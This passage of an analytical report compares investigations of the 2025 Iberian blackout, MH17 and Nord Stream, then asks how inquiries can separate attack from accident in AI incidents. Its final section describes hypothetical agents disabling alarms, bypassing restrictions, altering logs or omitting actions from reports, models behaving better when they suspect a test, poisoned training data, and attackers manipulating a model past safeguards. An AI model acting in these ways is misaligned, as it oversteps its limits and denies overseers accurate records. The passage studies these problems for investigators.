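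ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides from the European grid operators' association, gives the sequence of disconnections. Plants producing 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts in five provinces a second later. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. The grid's automatic defences then cut off customers. Cutting off customers helps when generation is short, but here it may have raised the voltage further by leaving the lines even more lightly loaded.

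### Who investigated

Spain's National Security Council ordered an inquiry on 30 April. According to the Spanish government committee's report, Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, chaired it. On the same day, the committee set up one working group on cyber security and digital systems (the cyber group) and another on grid operation (the grid group), much like the security and electric groups in 2003. The committee approved its report on 16 June, 49 days after the blackout.

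European Union rules also required an international panel of experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's 49 members, who came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and energy regulators. The panel first met on 12 May, published a factual report on 3 October and reported on the causes on 20 March 2026. Its two leaders worked for the Austrian and Hungarian operators, whose grids the blackout did not affect. This partly answers the critics' objection in 2003 that investigators were judging themselves, although Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was also on the panel.

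Portugal's grid operator and energy regulator were on the panel too, and Crónica Económica mentions a group led by the Spanish and Portuguese energy ministers. But the Spanish committee had no Portuguese members, and nobody on the European panel came from a police force or a computer security agency. So neither body carried out a joint search for an attacker of the kind the Task Force conducted for the US and Canada in 2003.

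Red Eléctrica (2025) presented its own report on 18 June, the day after the government's. It found that some power plants had disconnected when they should not have, and that others had broken the rules on voltage control. The government's committee had also criticised the plants, but it noted that Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer plants able to control voltage than in previous weeks, and had not replaced one that broke down the evening before the blackout. Consultants for the power companies, working with the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC (2025), disputed both accounts. The Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), ran its own inquiry and proposed changes to the rules in March 2026.

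### The search for an intruder

The cyber group's members came from the armed forces' Joint Cyberspace Command, the National Cryptologic Centre (part of Spain's intelligence service), two interior ministry offices that deal with critical infrastructure and cyber security, and the government's digital security department. The group formed six field teams, two from each of Spain's three national computer emergency response teams. Each field team included analysts for both office networks and the industrial networks that control equipment, and at least one police officer or civil guard. More than 75 people took part, 15 of whom analysed what the others had collected.

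The teams visited the control centres of 14 companies and, unlike the security group in 2003, read the logs. They examined records of user logins, particularly remote ones, and data from firewalls, anti-malware software and network sensors. They also interviewed staff. The group collected about 133 gigabytes of information. It prioritised the moment of the blackout and the 15 minutes before it, then worked back through that morning and the previous day, going no further than seven days before the blackout.

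The teams looked for unauthorised access, malicious code, unauthorised changes, movement between office and industrial networks, and commands the companies had not meant to send. To help them, the group studied the methods hackers had used against other countries' grids. It also compared more than 1,000 of the companies' public internet addresses with databases of known threats and weaknesses, and watched online forums for claims of responsibility. It found nothing relevant there, so it had no claim like the al-Qaeda communiqué to assess.

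The committee concluded that the group had found no "indications or evidence pointing to a cyberattack or cyber-incident, in the entities analysed" (translated from Spanish) that could have caused the crisis. It added that this conclusion took account of the scope and limits of the analysis. The wording is similar to that of 2003 but rests on better evidence, because the teams had read the logs.

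The group did find weaknesses, which it described as fairly common in other industries:

- Some equipment had known vulnerabilities, though there was no sign that anyone had exploited them.
- Some systems needed stronger login checks or stricter rules for users.
- Some companies did not separate their office and industrial networks well enough.
- Some did not keep checking for new vulnerabilities.
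- Some had no central store for their logs, or did not feed all the desirable records into it.

The last of these affects the finding itself, because the teams could search only the records that existed. The group recommended that companies collect their logs centrally and keep them for a long time, ideally two years.

The search had other limits. The plan covered Red Eléctrica, the companies' control centres and the power plants those centres run, but it provided for site inspections only at Red Eléctrica and the control centres. For the plants, the group relied on documents and on data it requested from the control centres. Because of the seven-day limit, the teams could also have missed a break-in that happened a month earlier, though they had a fair chance of seeing what the intruder did on the day of the blackout.

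The committee said the work on digital systems took more than 1,200 hours. If that figure covers everyone involved, it averages about 16 hours per person, which is not long for reviewing 14 companies' records.

### What the companies would not share

The Spanish committee had no compulsory powers and relied on voluntary cooperation. In early May it was still waiting for data from more than thirty companies and control centres, according to Crónica Económica. In the end the grid group sent 111 letters containing 770 requests, and the companies answered most of them. Some delays came from small plants that shared a grid connection through a jointly owned company, whose partners had to agree on whether to cooperate.

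The companies had a reason to hesitate. The committee promised confidentiality, but it also believed it could refer what it learned to authorities that could open proceedings.

The European panel had more trouble getting data. It had a legal mandate to collect data from the grid operators, but it also needed records from power plants and local distribution companies. In a letter of 28 May, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), ENTSO-E told Aagesen that Spanish companies were reluctant to share their data and that they said confidentiality rules prevented them. It asked for her help and suggested that the panel could take the data from the government's own investigation. In late June the Spanish government (2025) sent ENTSO-E's president a link to the public version of the committee's report.

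That version could not have filled the gaps. On 4 June the committee had asked 67 companies and other organisations for permission to publish details of the information they had supplied. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 did not give express permission. The committee therefore removed many names and figures, including the name of the plant whose operation it had linked to the first large oscillation. Several annexes contain only the word "confidential". The 14 companies that the cyber teams visited appear only as "Company 1" to "Company 14", so readers cannot tell whether they include the plant's owner.

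In mid-July, ENTSO-E (2025) announced that all parties had provided data, although its experts were still checking how complete it was. But when the factual report came out in October, Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, said that some companies had not consented to sending their data and that "some data simply doesn't exist" (Lusa, 2025). The power companies' consultants also complained that they needed information only Red Eléctrica had.

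The gaps remained in the final report. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that Portugal and France delivered their data on time. In Spain, missing fault records prevented the panel from finding out why some generating units had disconnected before the blackout. The panel could explain how high voltage brought down one plant after another, but not what had happened at every plant. This also matters for the security question, because it leaves the innocent explanation incomplete.

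### The judge's case

Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack within a day of the blackout. Judge José Luis Calama of Spain's National Court (Audiencia Nacional) still opened a case on 29 April, as Ara's *The National Court will investigate the blackout* (2025) reports. In the order (Audiencia Nacional, 2025), he wrote that the cause was still unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility. He asked for three reports on the cause. At the prosecutors' request, he also made the case secret so that nobody could use knowledge of its results to interfere with the investigation, according to Crónica Económica's *Apagón, el juez declara secreta la causa*.

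Calama closed the case in January 2026, having found not even a "minimal indication" of terrorist sabotage, as Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reports. El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* quotes him as ruling out "absolutely" any indication that computer terrorism was the cause. Strictly speaking, this is a strong statement about the evidence rather than a denial that an attack occurred. The dismissal was provisional, according to Ara's *Causes of the power outage*, and under Spanish law a judge can reopen such a case if new evidence appears.

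Most of the court's evidence came from the agencies that had staffed the committee's cyber group. The Joint Cyberspace Command, for example, told the judge that it had visited five control centres and seen no attack. The command's two teams had examined exactly five companies for the committee, so these were probably the same visits. The court's finding therefore provides little independent confirmation, and the same was true of the FBI's in 2003. The police, however, did their own review of 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica and found no mention of an intrusion.

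### Compared with 2003

| | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main inquiries | One Task Force for both countries | A Spanish committee, a European panel and a Spanish court |
| Who looked for an attacker | American and Canadian officials together | Spanish agencies |
| Compulsory powers | The US energy department had them; the Task Force had none in Canada | The committee had none; the panel had a mandate to collect grid operators' data; the judge had a court's powers |
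| Logs | The security group did not read them | The cyber group read them at 14 companies |
| First public denial of an attack | President Bush, after about four hours | Red Eléctrica, within a day |
| Findings on an attack | Day 97 (provisional) and day 235 | Day 49 (committee) and day 259 (court) |
| Findings on the technical cause | Day 97 and day 235 | Day 49 (committee) and day 326 (panel) |

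Bush in 2003 and the grid operator in 2025 both denied an attack before anyone could have checked properly. The operator had more information than Bush but was also one of the organisations under investigation. The committee later limited its finding to the companies it had analysed, but according to AP, Aagesen ruled out a cyberattack completely when she presented the report on 17 June.

The lack of a joint search for an attacker probably did little harm because the trouble began in Spain. No power plant in Portugal disconnected before 12:33:18, by which time the collapse could no longer be stopped. If the first plants to disconnect had been Portuguese, the Spanish teams would have been examining control centres in the wrong country. Canada's lack of compulsory powers in 2003 probably did little harm for much the same reason.

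Within Spain, the committee linked the two questions more closely than the Task Force had. The energy ministry chose which control centres the cyber teams should visit and updated the list as the grid group's analysis progressed. An official from the grid group also attended the cyber group. The engineers' results therefore influenced whose logs the specialists would read, which went beyond the liaison sub-team's role in 2003. This is a good argument for keeping both questions in one inquiry, because Spain's grid has many small companies, and teams that chose sites without the engineers' help could easily have spent their 1,200 hours in the wrong places.

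The link ended when the committee reported in June. The European panel kept studying the causes for another nine months and found that many plants' protection settings, which determine when a plant disconnects, broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. A plant would disconnect in the same way whether an engineer had set it wrongly or an intruder had changed the setting. Carelessness is much more likely, since a hacker would have had to alter settings at many different plants. Damian Cortinas, who chaired ENTSO-E's board, also said in October that nothing in the findings up to then indicated a cyberattack, according to *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* in The Sun (Malaysia). But the panel had no security specialists who could check for tampering, and the judge closed the criminal case about two months before the panel's final report.

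An advantage of separate inquiries was that a judge could open a case without accepting Red Eléctrica's word. But the inquiries lacked the shared store of evidence that the 2003 investigators had. The European panel was still asking for Spanish companies' data four weeks after the Spanish committee had begun collecting it, and the committee's promise of confidentiality to those companies made the data harder to pass on.

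## How do other cross-border inquiries separate the cause from the culprit?

After the Iberian blackout, engineers and a judge investigated the same event without a shared store of evidence. Aviation has had international rules for accident inquiries since 1951. That year, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted them as Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation.

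### Who leads after an air accident

The current edition of the annex, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), requires the country where an aircraft crashes to open and lead an investigation. That country may hand all or part of the work to another country by agreement. If the crash happens outside any country's territory, the country that registered the aircraft leads.

Four other countries have a right to take part: those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the one where the airline is based. Their representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. A country involved only because its citizens died may send an expert, who can visit the scene and receive the final report but otherwise sees only the facts that the lead country has approved for publication.

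Under these rules, governments don't have to negotiate over membership while evidence is disappearing. In 2003 the Task Force's co-chairs did not announce their working groups until day 13.

Annex 13 also deals with disagreement more openly than the Task Force did, which published a single agreed text. The lead country sends a draft of the final report to the other participants, who have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead country must then include the substance of their comments in the report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the comments. Readers can therefore learn that a participating country disputed a technical finding.

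Under the annex, an investigation's sole aim is to prevent accidents, and it must be separate from any proceedings to apportion blame. The lead country may not release witness statements, cockpit recordings or the investigators' own analysis for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future inquiries. ICAO reasons that people will stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used elsewhere.

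Separate inquiries may still need the same physical evidence. ICAO suggests that a court official could carry a flight recorder to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody while the safety investigators read the data.

### When the accident may be a crime

If investigators know or suspect that someone interfered unlawfully with a flight, the head of the investigation must immediately ensure that the aviation security authorities of the countries concerned are informed. The annex does not require the safety investigators to stop.

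In March 2026, ICAO announced changes to the annex because authorities in some countries had nevertheless ended investigations, or transferred them entirely to other organisations, after suspected interference. The final reports were late or never appeared. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, describes parallel criminal or judicial proceedings as the most common source of such delays.

The changes, which apply from 23 November 2028, clarify that safety investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance also suggests options for a country with a conflict of interest, such as giving the inquiry to another country or inviting outside observers. ICAO can't force a government to do either.

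The United States has a more definite rule for handing over the lead. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally has priority over other federal agencies in investigating an air accident. Two things can change this:

- If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime and tells the board, the board must take steps to preserve evidence of it.
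- If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that such a crime may have caused the accident, the board must give up its priority to the FBI.

The attorney general needs only a reasonable indication that a crime may have taken place. The board may continue its own investigation after the handover, and the agencies must exchange information in good time.

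Congress added these provisions in 2000. They establish who decides that an attack is likely enough for the police to take over, which the Task Force's proposed plan for future blackout inquiries left open. They do not cover the opposite case, in which the FBI finds nothing and somebody has to decide when to give priority back. The security group faced a similar decision in 2003 when it chose to stop collecting evidence.

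### Flight MH17: finding the cause

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where government troops were fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch.

Ukraine had the right to lead the safety investigation and began one. On 23 July it formally transferred the lead to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents of all kinds. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17*, Ukraine asked for this because the flight had left from the Netherlands and so many of the dead were Dutch. Kuipers, Verolme and Muller (2020), two of whom had helped to run the investigation, add in *Lessons from the MH-17 transboundary disaster investigation* that the Dutch had the capacity for such an inquiry and that Ukraine was at war.

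Without the transfer, the Netherlands would have had only the limited rights that the ordinary rules give a country whose citizens died, because it had not registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft.

Ten other countries contributed to the safety investigation, including Ukraine, Malaysia, the United States and Russia. Russia's participation was awkward because it was accused of withholding evidence and supporting the separatists. But an inquiry that does not assign guilt can include a country under suspicion, and may get radar data or technical knowledge from it that a prosecutor would struggle to obtain.

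The Dutch Safety Board could not send its own people to the crash site at first. The Dutch government believed that investigators looking for the cause would be in more danger there than forensic staff, relatives or journalists, and recovering the bodies came first. The board began with the flight recorders, satellite images and radar data, and later had the front of the aircraft rebuilt from wreckage at a Dutch air base. The board normally had a staff of about 70. According to Leiden University (2020), the work required almost 250 people, and the board had to postpone all its other investigations.

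The Dutch Safety Board published its findings on 13 October 2015, 453 days after the MH17 crash. Its *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* identifies the type of warhead and the system that launched it. The board placed the launch within an area of 320 square kilometres and left the question of who fired the missile to the criminal investigation. It also examined why airliners were still flying over a war zone, which is important for preventing a repeat but would not have helped to convict anyone.

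### Flight MH17: finding the culprits

Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Ukraine set up a joint investigation team of police and prosecutors on 7 August 2014, three weeks after the crash. Malaysia first worked mainly on the safety investigation and joined the team later, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Documents*. Russia was not a member.

In such a team, countries investigating with a shared aim agree on how to collect evidence, so that courts in one country can use what police in another gather. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Criminal investigation JIT MH17*, the agreement allowed Dutch and Australian police to work alongside Ukrainian officers in Ukraine. They kept a permanent field office there until February 2022.

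Ukraine's membership was a weakness because Ukraine was a party to the conflict and some people blamed its forces for the crash. The other members therefore constantly checked the evidence and the results. The 2003 investigators had checked FirstEnergy's data in much the same way.

The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT presentation first results MH17 criminal investigation* (2016) reports that in two years the joint investigation team examined thousands of pieces of wreckage, assessed about 150,000 intercepted telephone calls, interviewed more than 200 witnesses and sent 60 requests for legal assistance to more than twenty countries. The team identified the launch site as a field of about 500 by 600 metres near Pervomaiskyi, roughly a thousandth of the area that the safety board had given. The field was in territory that pro-Russian fighters controlled, and the team concluded that the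 launcher had come from Russia and returned there.

The team had to prove things the safety board had already found. In the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the weapon system* (2016), Gerrit Thiry, who led the Dutch police investigators, and Susanne Huiberts, a specialist on the team, explained that a criminal court needs a much higher standard of evidence, from sources that can be disclosed in public. The investigators also had to ask whether someone could have launched the missile by accident, since this affects guilt but not the cause of the crash.

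On 17 November 2022, more than eight years after the crash, a Dutch court sentenced three men, Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko, to life imprisonment and acquitted a fourth, Pulatov. The team reported on other suspects in February 2023 but did not have concrete enough evidence for new prosecutions. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), President Vladimir Putin had immunity as a head of state, and prosecutors expected the International Criminal Court and the European Court of Human Rights to use the team's evidence. In May 2025 ICAO's council found Russia responsible, which NL Times' *MH17 criminal investigation* lists as a decision by a "UN Council".

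### What the two investigations could share

Dutch law treats objects and people's statements very differently. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the coordination protocol Safety Board for Safety* (2008) sets out the general rules for whenever the safety board and prosecutors investigate the same event. If both want an object, the prosecutors seize it and the board may examine it. Neither side may run a test that would destroy evidence until the other agrees.

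Nobody may use statements to the safety board as evidence in a criminal, civil or disciplinary case without the express consent of the person who made them, except to prosecute perjury before the board. A court also can't call the board's investigators as witnesses about their own inquiry. Recorder data normally has similar protection, but prosecutors may demand the data in cases of murder, manslaughter, hostage-taking or terrorism.

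The protection extends beyond the court hearing. The board normally asks prosecutors whether they are investigating the same event, but it may choose not to if it has no good reason to think they are, because asking might make people suspect that reporting an accident to the board would set off a criminal case.

The two MH17 investigations did share physical evidence. In August 2015 they jointly announced that both would use suspected missile parts found at the crash site, according to the Dutch Safety Board. The prosecutors also cited the board's work in ruling out lightning and a meteor when they explained why they had soon concentrated on a crime, in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020), a statement to the court. The security group had relied on the engineers in a similar way in 2003.

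Because of this sharing, the agreement between the two investigations is not fully independent confirmation. If someone had planted the missile parts, both could have been misled. But the criminal investigators also had much other evidence, including intercepted calls, witnesses who had seen the launcher on the road, and tests that detonated a warhead beside aluminium panels, which makes the case for a Buk missile much stronger than the recovered parts alone would.

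### The joint team Sweden declined

The Nord Stream investigations show what can happen when a country considers its evidence too sensitive to share with a joint team. On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. The leaks were in the Swedish and Danish economic zones, outside either country's territorial waters. Sweden, Denmark and Germany all opened investigations, and no rule like Annex 13 put any one of them in charge.

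Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, proposed a formal joint team. Mats Ljungqvist, the Swedish prosecutor in charge of the case, said in October 2022 that Sweden had declined because the team's legal agreements would have required it to share information from its investigation, some of which was secret for reasons directly linked to national security. Sweden was already cooperating with the other two countries and rejected only the binding commitment.

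The Swedish prosecutor confirmed on 18 November 2022 that the explosions were sabotage, after investigators had found traces of explosives. The three countries then reached different results:

| Country | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Closed its case on 7 February 2024 because it lacked jurisdiction; gave Germany material that could serve as evidence |
| Denmark | Closed its case on 26 February 2024; found deliberate sabotage but insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark |
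| Germany | Continued, and obtained arrest warrants for Ukrainian suspects |

The German case then depended on courts in other countries. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to hand over one suspect, and the next month Italy handed over another. That left Germany to pursue the prosecution more than three years after the explosions.

A joint team might not have been much faster, since finding the suspects and getting them to Germany would still have been difficult. Its absence probably mattered more for what the public could check. Sweden and Denmark announced their conclusions but kept most of the evidence secret, and there was no separate safety investigation to publish a technical account. Russia, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, complained that it had been shut out and asked the UN Security Council for an international inquiry, but the council did not adopt its proposal.

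### Set against the 2003 design

The Task Force was the fastest of the inquiries that answered both questions:

| Inquiry | Finding on the cause | Finding on a culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | Day 97, final on day 235 | No attack found: day 97, final on day 235 |
| Flight MH17 | Day 453 | Three convictions on day 3,045 |
| Nord Stream | Sabotage confirmed on day 53 | No verdict when Italy handed over a suspect in November 2025 |

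The entries in the last column are not directly comparable, because the security group needed only to satisfy itself that nobody had attacked the grid, while the Dutch court had to be sure that particular people were guilty. If the security group had found an intruder, a criminal case would probably have taken years too. The MH17 investigations show the advantage of separating the cause from the culprit in such a case, because airlines and regulators could act on the safety findings seven years before the verdict.

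The Task Force could handle secret material more easily than either set of prosecutors because no court would demand the evidence behind its conclusions. American and Canadian intelligence officers could discuss the material in secret and then publish a conclusion. This makes cooperation easier, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

The United States was not a member of the MH17 team but gave it a report that could be used in court. Dutch military intelligence and a Dutch terrorism prosecutor were allowed to see the secret material behind the report, and they supported its conclusion. A country in Sweden's position could offer something similar without joining a team, though the defence might reasonably object that it could not examine the source.

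Aviation investigations and joint police teams both have more legal power across borders than the Task Force had. Annex 13 obliges countries to give the lead investigator relevant information on request, and the MH17 team's agreement let foreign police work in Ukraine. In 2003 the Task Force could only ask Canadian companies for help. But these powers depend on governments' cooperation, and neither the annex nor the joint team could make Russia hand over the people who had ordered or fired the missile.

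The 2003 design looks weakest in its treatment of witnesses. Its confidentiality agreement covered what investigators told the press and public but not the use of witnesses' statements in court, and the security group included police officers. An employee who had shared a password or left a server room unlocked would have had a reason to keep quiet about the kind of mistake the group needed to uncover. Under the Dutch rules, the employee could have told the safety board, and prosecutors who wanted the same information would have had to get it themselves.

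## Why is attack harder to tell from accident when an AI system is involved?

In 2003 only people could have attacked the grid, so the security and electric groups could divide the work according to whether someone had interfered with it on purpose. An AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, can have at least four kinds of cause.

| Cause | What happens | What it might have been in Ohio in 2003 |
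|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses a working AI system to do harm | An employee with a valid login silences the alarms |
| Tampering | An attacker alters the system or the data that trained it | A hacker rewrites the alarm program |
| Error | The system fails because of a mistake in its design or use | The race condition in the alarm software |
| Uninstructed conduct | The system pursues a harmful course of action that nobody asked for | Nothing comparable |

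The security group asked whether anyone had acted maliciously. The answer is yes for misuse and tampering and no for error, but uninstructed conduct doesn't fit either answer. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, had been looking after FirstEnergy's computers and switched off the alarms because they kept interrupting its work. The security group would have found no hacker or disloyal employee, and the electric group would have blamed the company for supervising the agent badly. Both findings would have been correct, but neither would have shown why the agent switched off the alarms or whether the same model might do so in another control room.

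Whether an AI system acted without instruction or an ordinary software fault occurred affects how investigators should search. Unlike an ordinary fault, a system pursuing some aim might try to conceal what it did by altering a log or giving a false report, so investigators can't take its records on trust. If the aim is only to decide who was responsible, it is reasonable to treat uninstructed conduct as a design error, since the developer trained the model badly. The root cause analysis of 2003 would probably have stopped at that neglected duty.

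Some existing schemes for classifying AI incidents allow for this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes one from MIT's AI Risk Repository that records separately what kind of entity caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional and when it arose. Another scheme labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Such labels would have helped readers of the 2003 report, whose statements about an attack vary in strength.

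### The Binance theft

Causes can also combine, as they did when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The company traced the attack to June, when an engineer who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malware instead (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance noticed the malware and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.

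In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they posed as a nonexistent company, held several interviews and then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises payments. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP, before moving on to bitcoin and other currencies.

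The theft was obviously malicious, but mistakes at Binance helped the thieves. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, lists an overly broad permission for deploying software among the steps of the attack. Binance also admitted that it lost valuable time during the theft working out how to revoke access. An inquiry that only identified the thieves would not have fixed either problem.

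It is not clear whether the hackers misused the AI tool or tampered with it. Binance's list of their techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling", which suggests tampering. In Constantin's account, they simply used the tool, which suggests that it was working normally but unauthorized people were using it. If so, Binance needs to control access to the tool more tightly. If the hackers altered the tool, Binance also needs a way to detect changes to it.

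On 30 October, the company suggested in Binance's *Security Incident Update* that the incident might involve one engineer's laptop. Four days later, it described several infected computers and a five-month campaign. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found the hackers had started preparing only 36 hours before the theft. Both accounts may be right, because TRM Labs presumably relied on blockchain records, which would not show a fake job interview. Investigators with only those records would have missed most of the attack.

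Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that on 31 October, two days after the theft, the FBI stated that North Korea "was responsible". The FBI linked the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation, as several blockchain investigation firms had already done. North Korea denied responsibility on 2 November, but the denial is weak evidence, since a guilty government would probably have denied it too. The attribution to North Korea is fairly convincing because the investigators agree, but it doesn't establish what the AI tool contributed to the theft.

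### How much did AI matter?

Segal thought the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said every other step, such as a fake recruiter or a malicious file, was conventional and "none of it required a model". According to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026), other security experts suspected that the hackers had used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. They pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks, but nobody has confirmed their suspicion. Both views could be true, because the hackers could have used AI for steps that did not require it. Precision is weak evidence of AI, since skilled people with five months to prepare can also be precise.

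The speed of the theft, another argument for AI, doesn't prove that the hackers used it. They took the money in as little as 20 minutes, and Eric Jardine of the analysis firm Chainalysis told Sabin that a computer must have approved the transactions, but an ordinary script can do that. According to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought that the laundering afterwards was probably automated under human oversight rather than the work of an AI agent. The hackers may not have done the laundering themselves, since the researcher Michael Barnhart said that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers. If he is right, the speed of the laundering doesn't show how the hackers broke in.

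By the electric group's test, Binance's AI tool may not count as a cause, even if the hackers went through it, because the theft might well have happened without it. The hackers had already infected two engineers' computers by other means and could have tried the same tricks on the wallet developers. Investigators would need to report separately whether the AI system was involved and whether the harm depended on it.

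Investigators may not be able to establish either. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had used a "self-destruct mechanism" that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. So if the AI tool's records show nothing unusual, investigators can't conclude much from that. Binance has hired a security company to check its findings.

### The espionage case

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its own staff had identified and disrupted a cyber espionage campaign (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic, 2025). The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the agent automated 80–90% of the intrusion process, from reconnaissance to preparing data for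 removal. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

This was misuse, but a weakness in the model's safeguards also contributed, because the attackers had to manipulate the model into helping them. Anthropic says its safeguards are generally effective and that malicious actors keep looking for ways around them. That may be fair, but the company was judging its own product, much as the Canadian nuclear regulator did in 2003.

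Anthropic also held most of the evidence about how the attackers had used the model. The attackers' instructions passed through the company's service, while the targets could see only what reached their own networks, where an AI agent's commands may look like those of a fast human hacker. In 2003, other organisations held copies of FirstEnergy's data that could be used to check the company's account, but outsiders had no similar way to check Anthropic's account of the prompts.

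Anthropic's incentives were mixed. A developer would rather describe an incident as a sophisticated attack than as a poor safeguard. However, Anthropic volunteered that its own product had done most of the work, which is embarrassing but also advertises what the product can do.

A developer's view is also incomplete. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can observe a dangerous event in its own systems without seeing the harm, because that happens elsewhere. In an espionage case, only the targets may be able to tell which files the attackers took, so an inquiry would need records from both the developer and the targets.

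### Harm that nobody ordered

There is less evidence about AI systems acting without instructions. Gomez and colleagues used ten documented incidents to test criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They classed only one, "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent", as loss of control. Under the criteria, it warranted an "alert", which means sharing information or offering support, while state-sponsored espionage with AI warranted immediate international coordination. A developer's loss of control would have triggered the stronger response even without any harm, so this incident evidently fell short of that. The ten incidents were meant to cover different kinds of risk, so they do not show how common such conduct is.

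Showing that nobody instructed an AI system to act as it did is as hard as showing that no hacker was involved in the 2003 blackout. Someone might have hidden a command in a web page that the agent read. A user might have given a vague order that the agent carried out in a harmful way. An attacker might have tampered with the training data months earlier, so that the model misbehaved later without further prompting. Recent research shows that tampered training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave, so a clean screening result makes tampering less likely but does not rule it out.

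Investigators must also distinguish uninstructed conduct from error. If an agent deletes the wrong database with a single command, it has probably misread something. If it gets around a restriction, deletes the database and then leaves the deletion out of its report, error is a much less convincing explanation. The damage is the same in both cases, so investigators would need the full sequence of actions to tell them apart.

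Some harms have no sequence of events like the blackout's. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues argue that, for such harms, nobody can determine for a single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Investigators would have to study whole populations, without a baseline like 15:05 on 14 August, when the grid was still sound.

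### Running it again

The 2003 investigators could simulate the afternoon's events in a computer model because electricity follows known physical laws. GE's engineers could also reproduce the alarm failure in a laboratory.

An AI system's conduct may not repeat. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share q of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n re-runs is then

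1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the chance q that any one re-run shows the conduct is 1%, 20 re-runs have only an 18% chance of showing it at least once, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Investigators who saw nothing in 20 re-runs would therefore have learned very little.

A model may also behave better if it suspects that the re-run is a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour. But in the worst case, a model that suspected a test this often would behave well every time it did, and would show the harmful conduct in only 4% of the runs that would otherwise have shown it. With q at 1%, the rate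 would fall to 0.04%, and 300 re-runs would have about an 11% chance of showing the conduct at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 7,500 re-runs.

A replay of a real incident, with the original files and messages, might look less like a test to the model than an evaluation written from scratch would. Investigators of AI incidents also have an advantage over those of 2003, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas nobody could copy the grid. If the developer has also saved the inputs and the random numbers, it may be able to repeat the run closely and then change one thing at a time. Replacing the suspicious prompt with a harmless one tests for misuse, and replacing the running model with an archived copy tests for tampering after release. These tests depend on someone having saved the necessary material before the incident.

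### The records that would settle it

Five kinds of record would do most to separate the possible causes.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Whether anyone asked for the harm, openly or in a hidden instruction | The operator may not have everything the user supplied |
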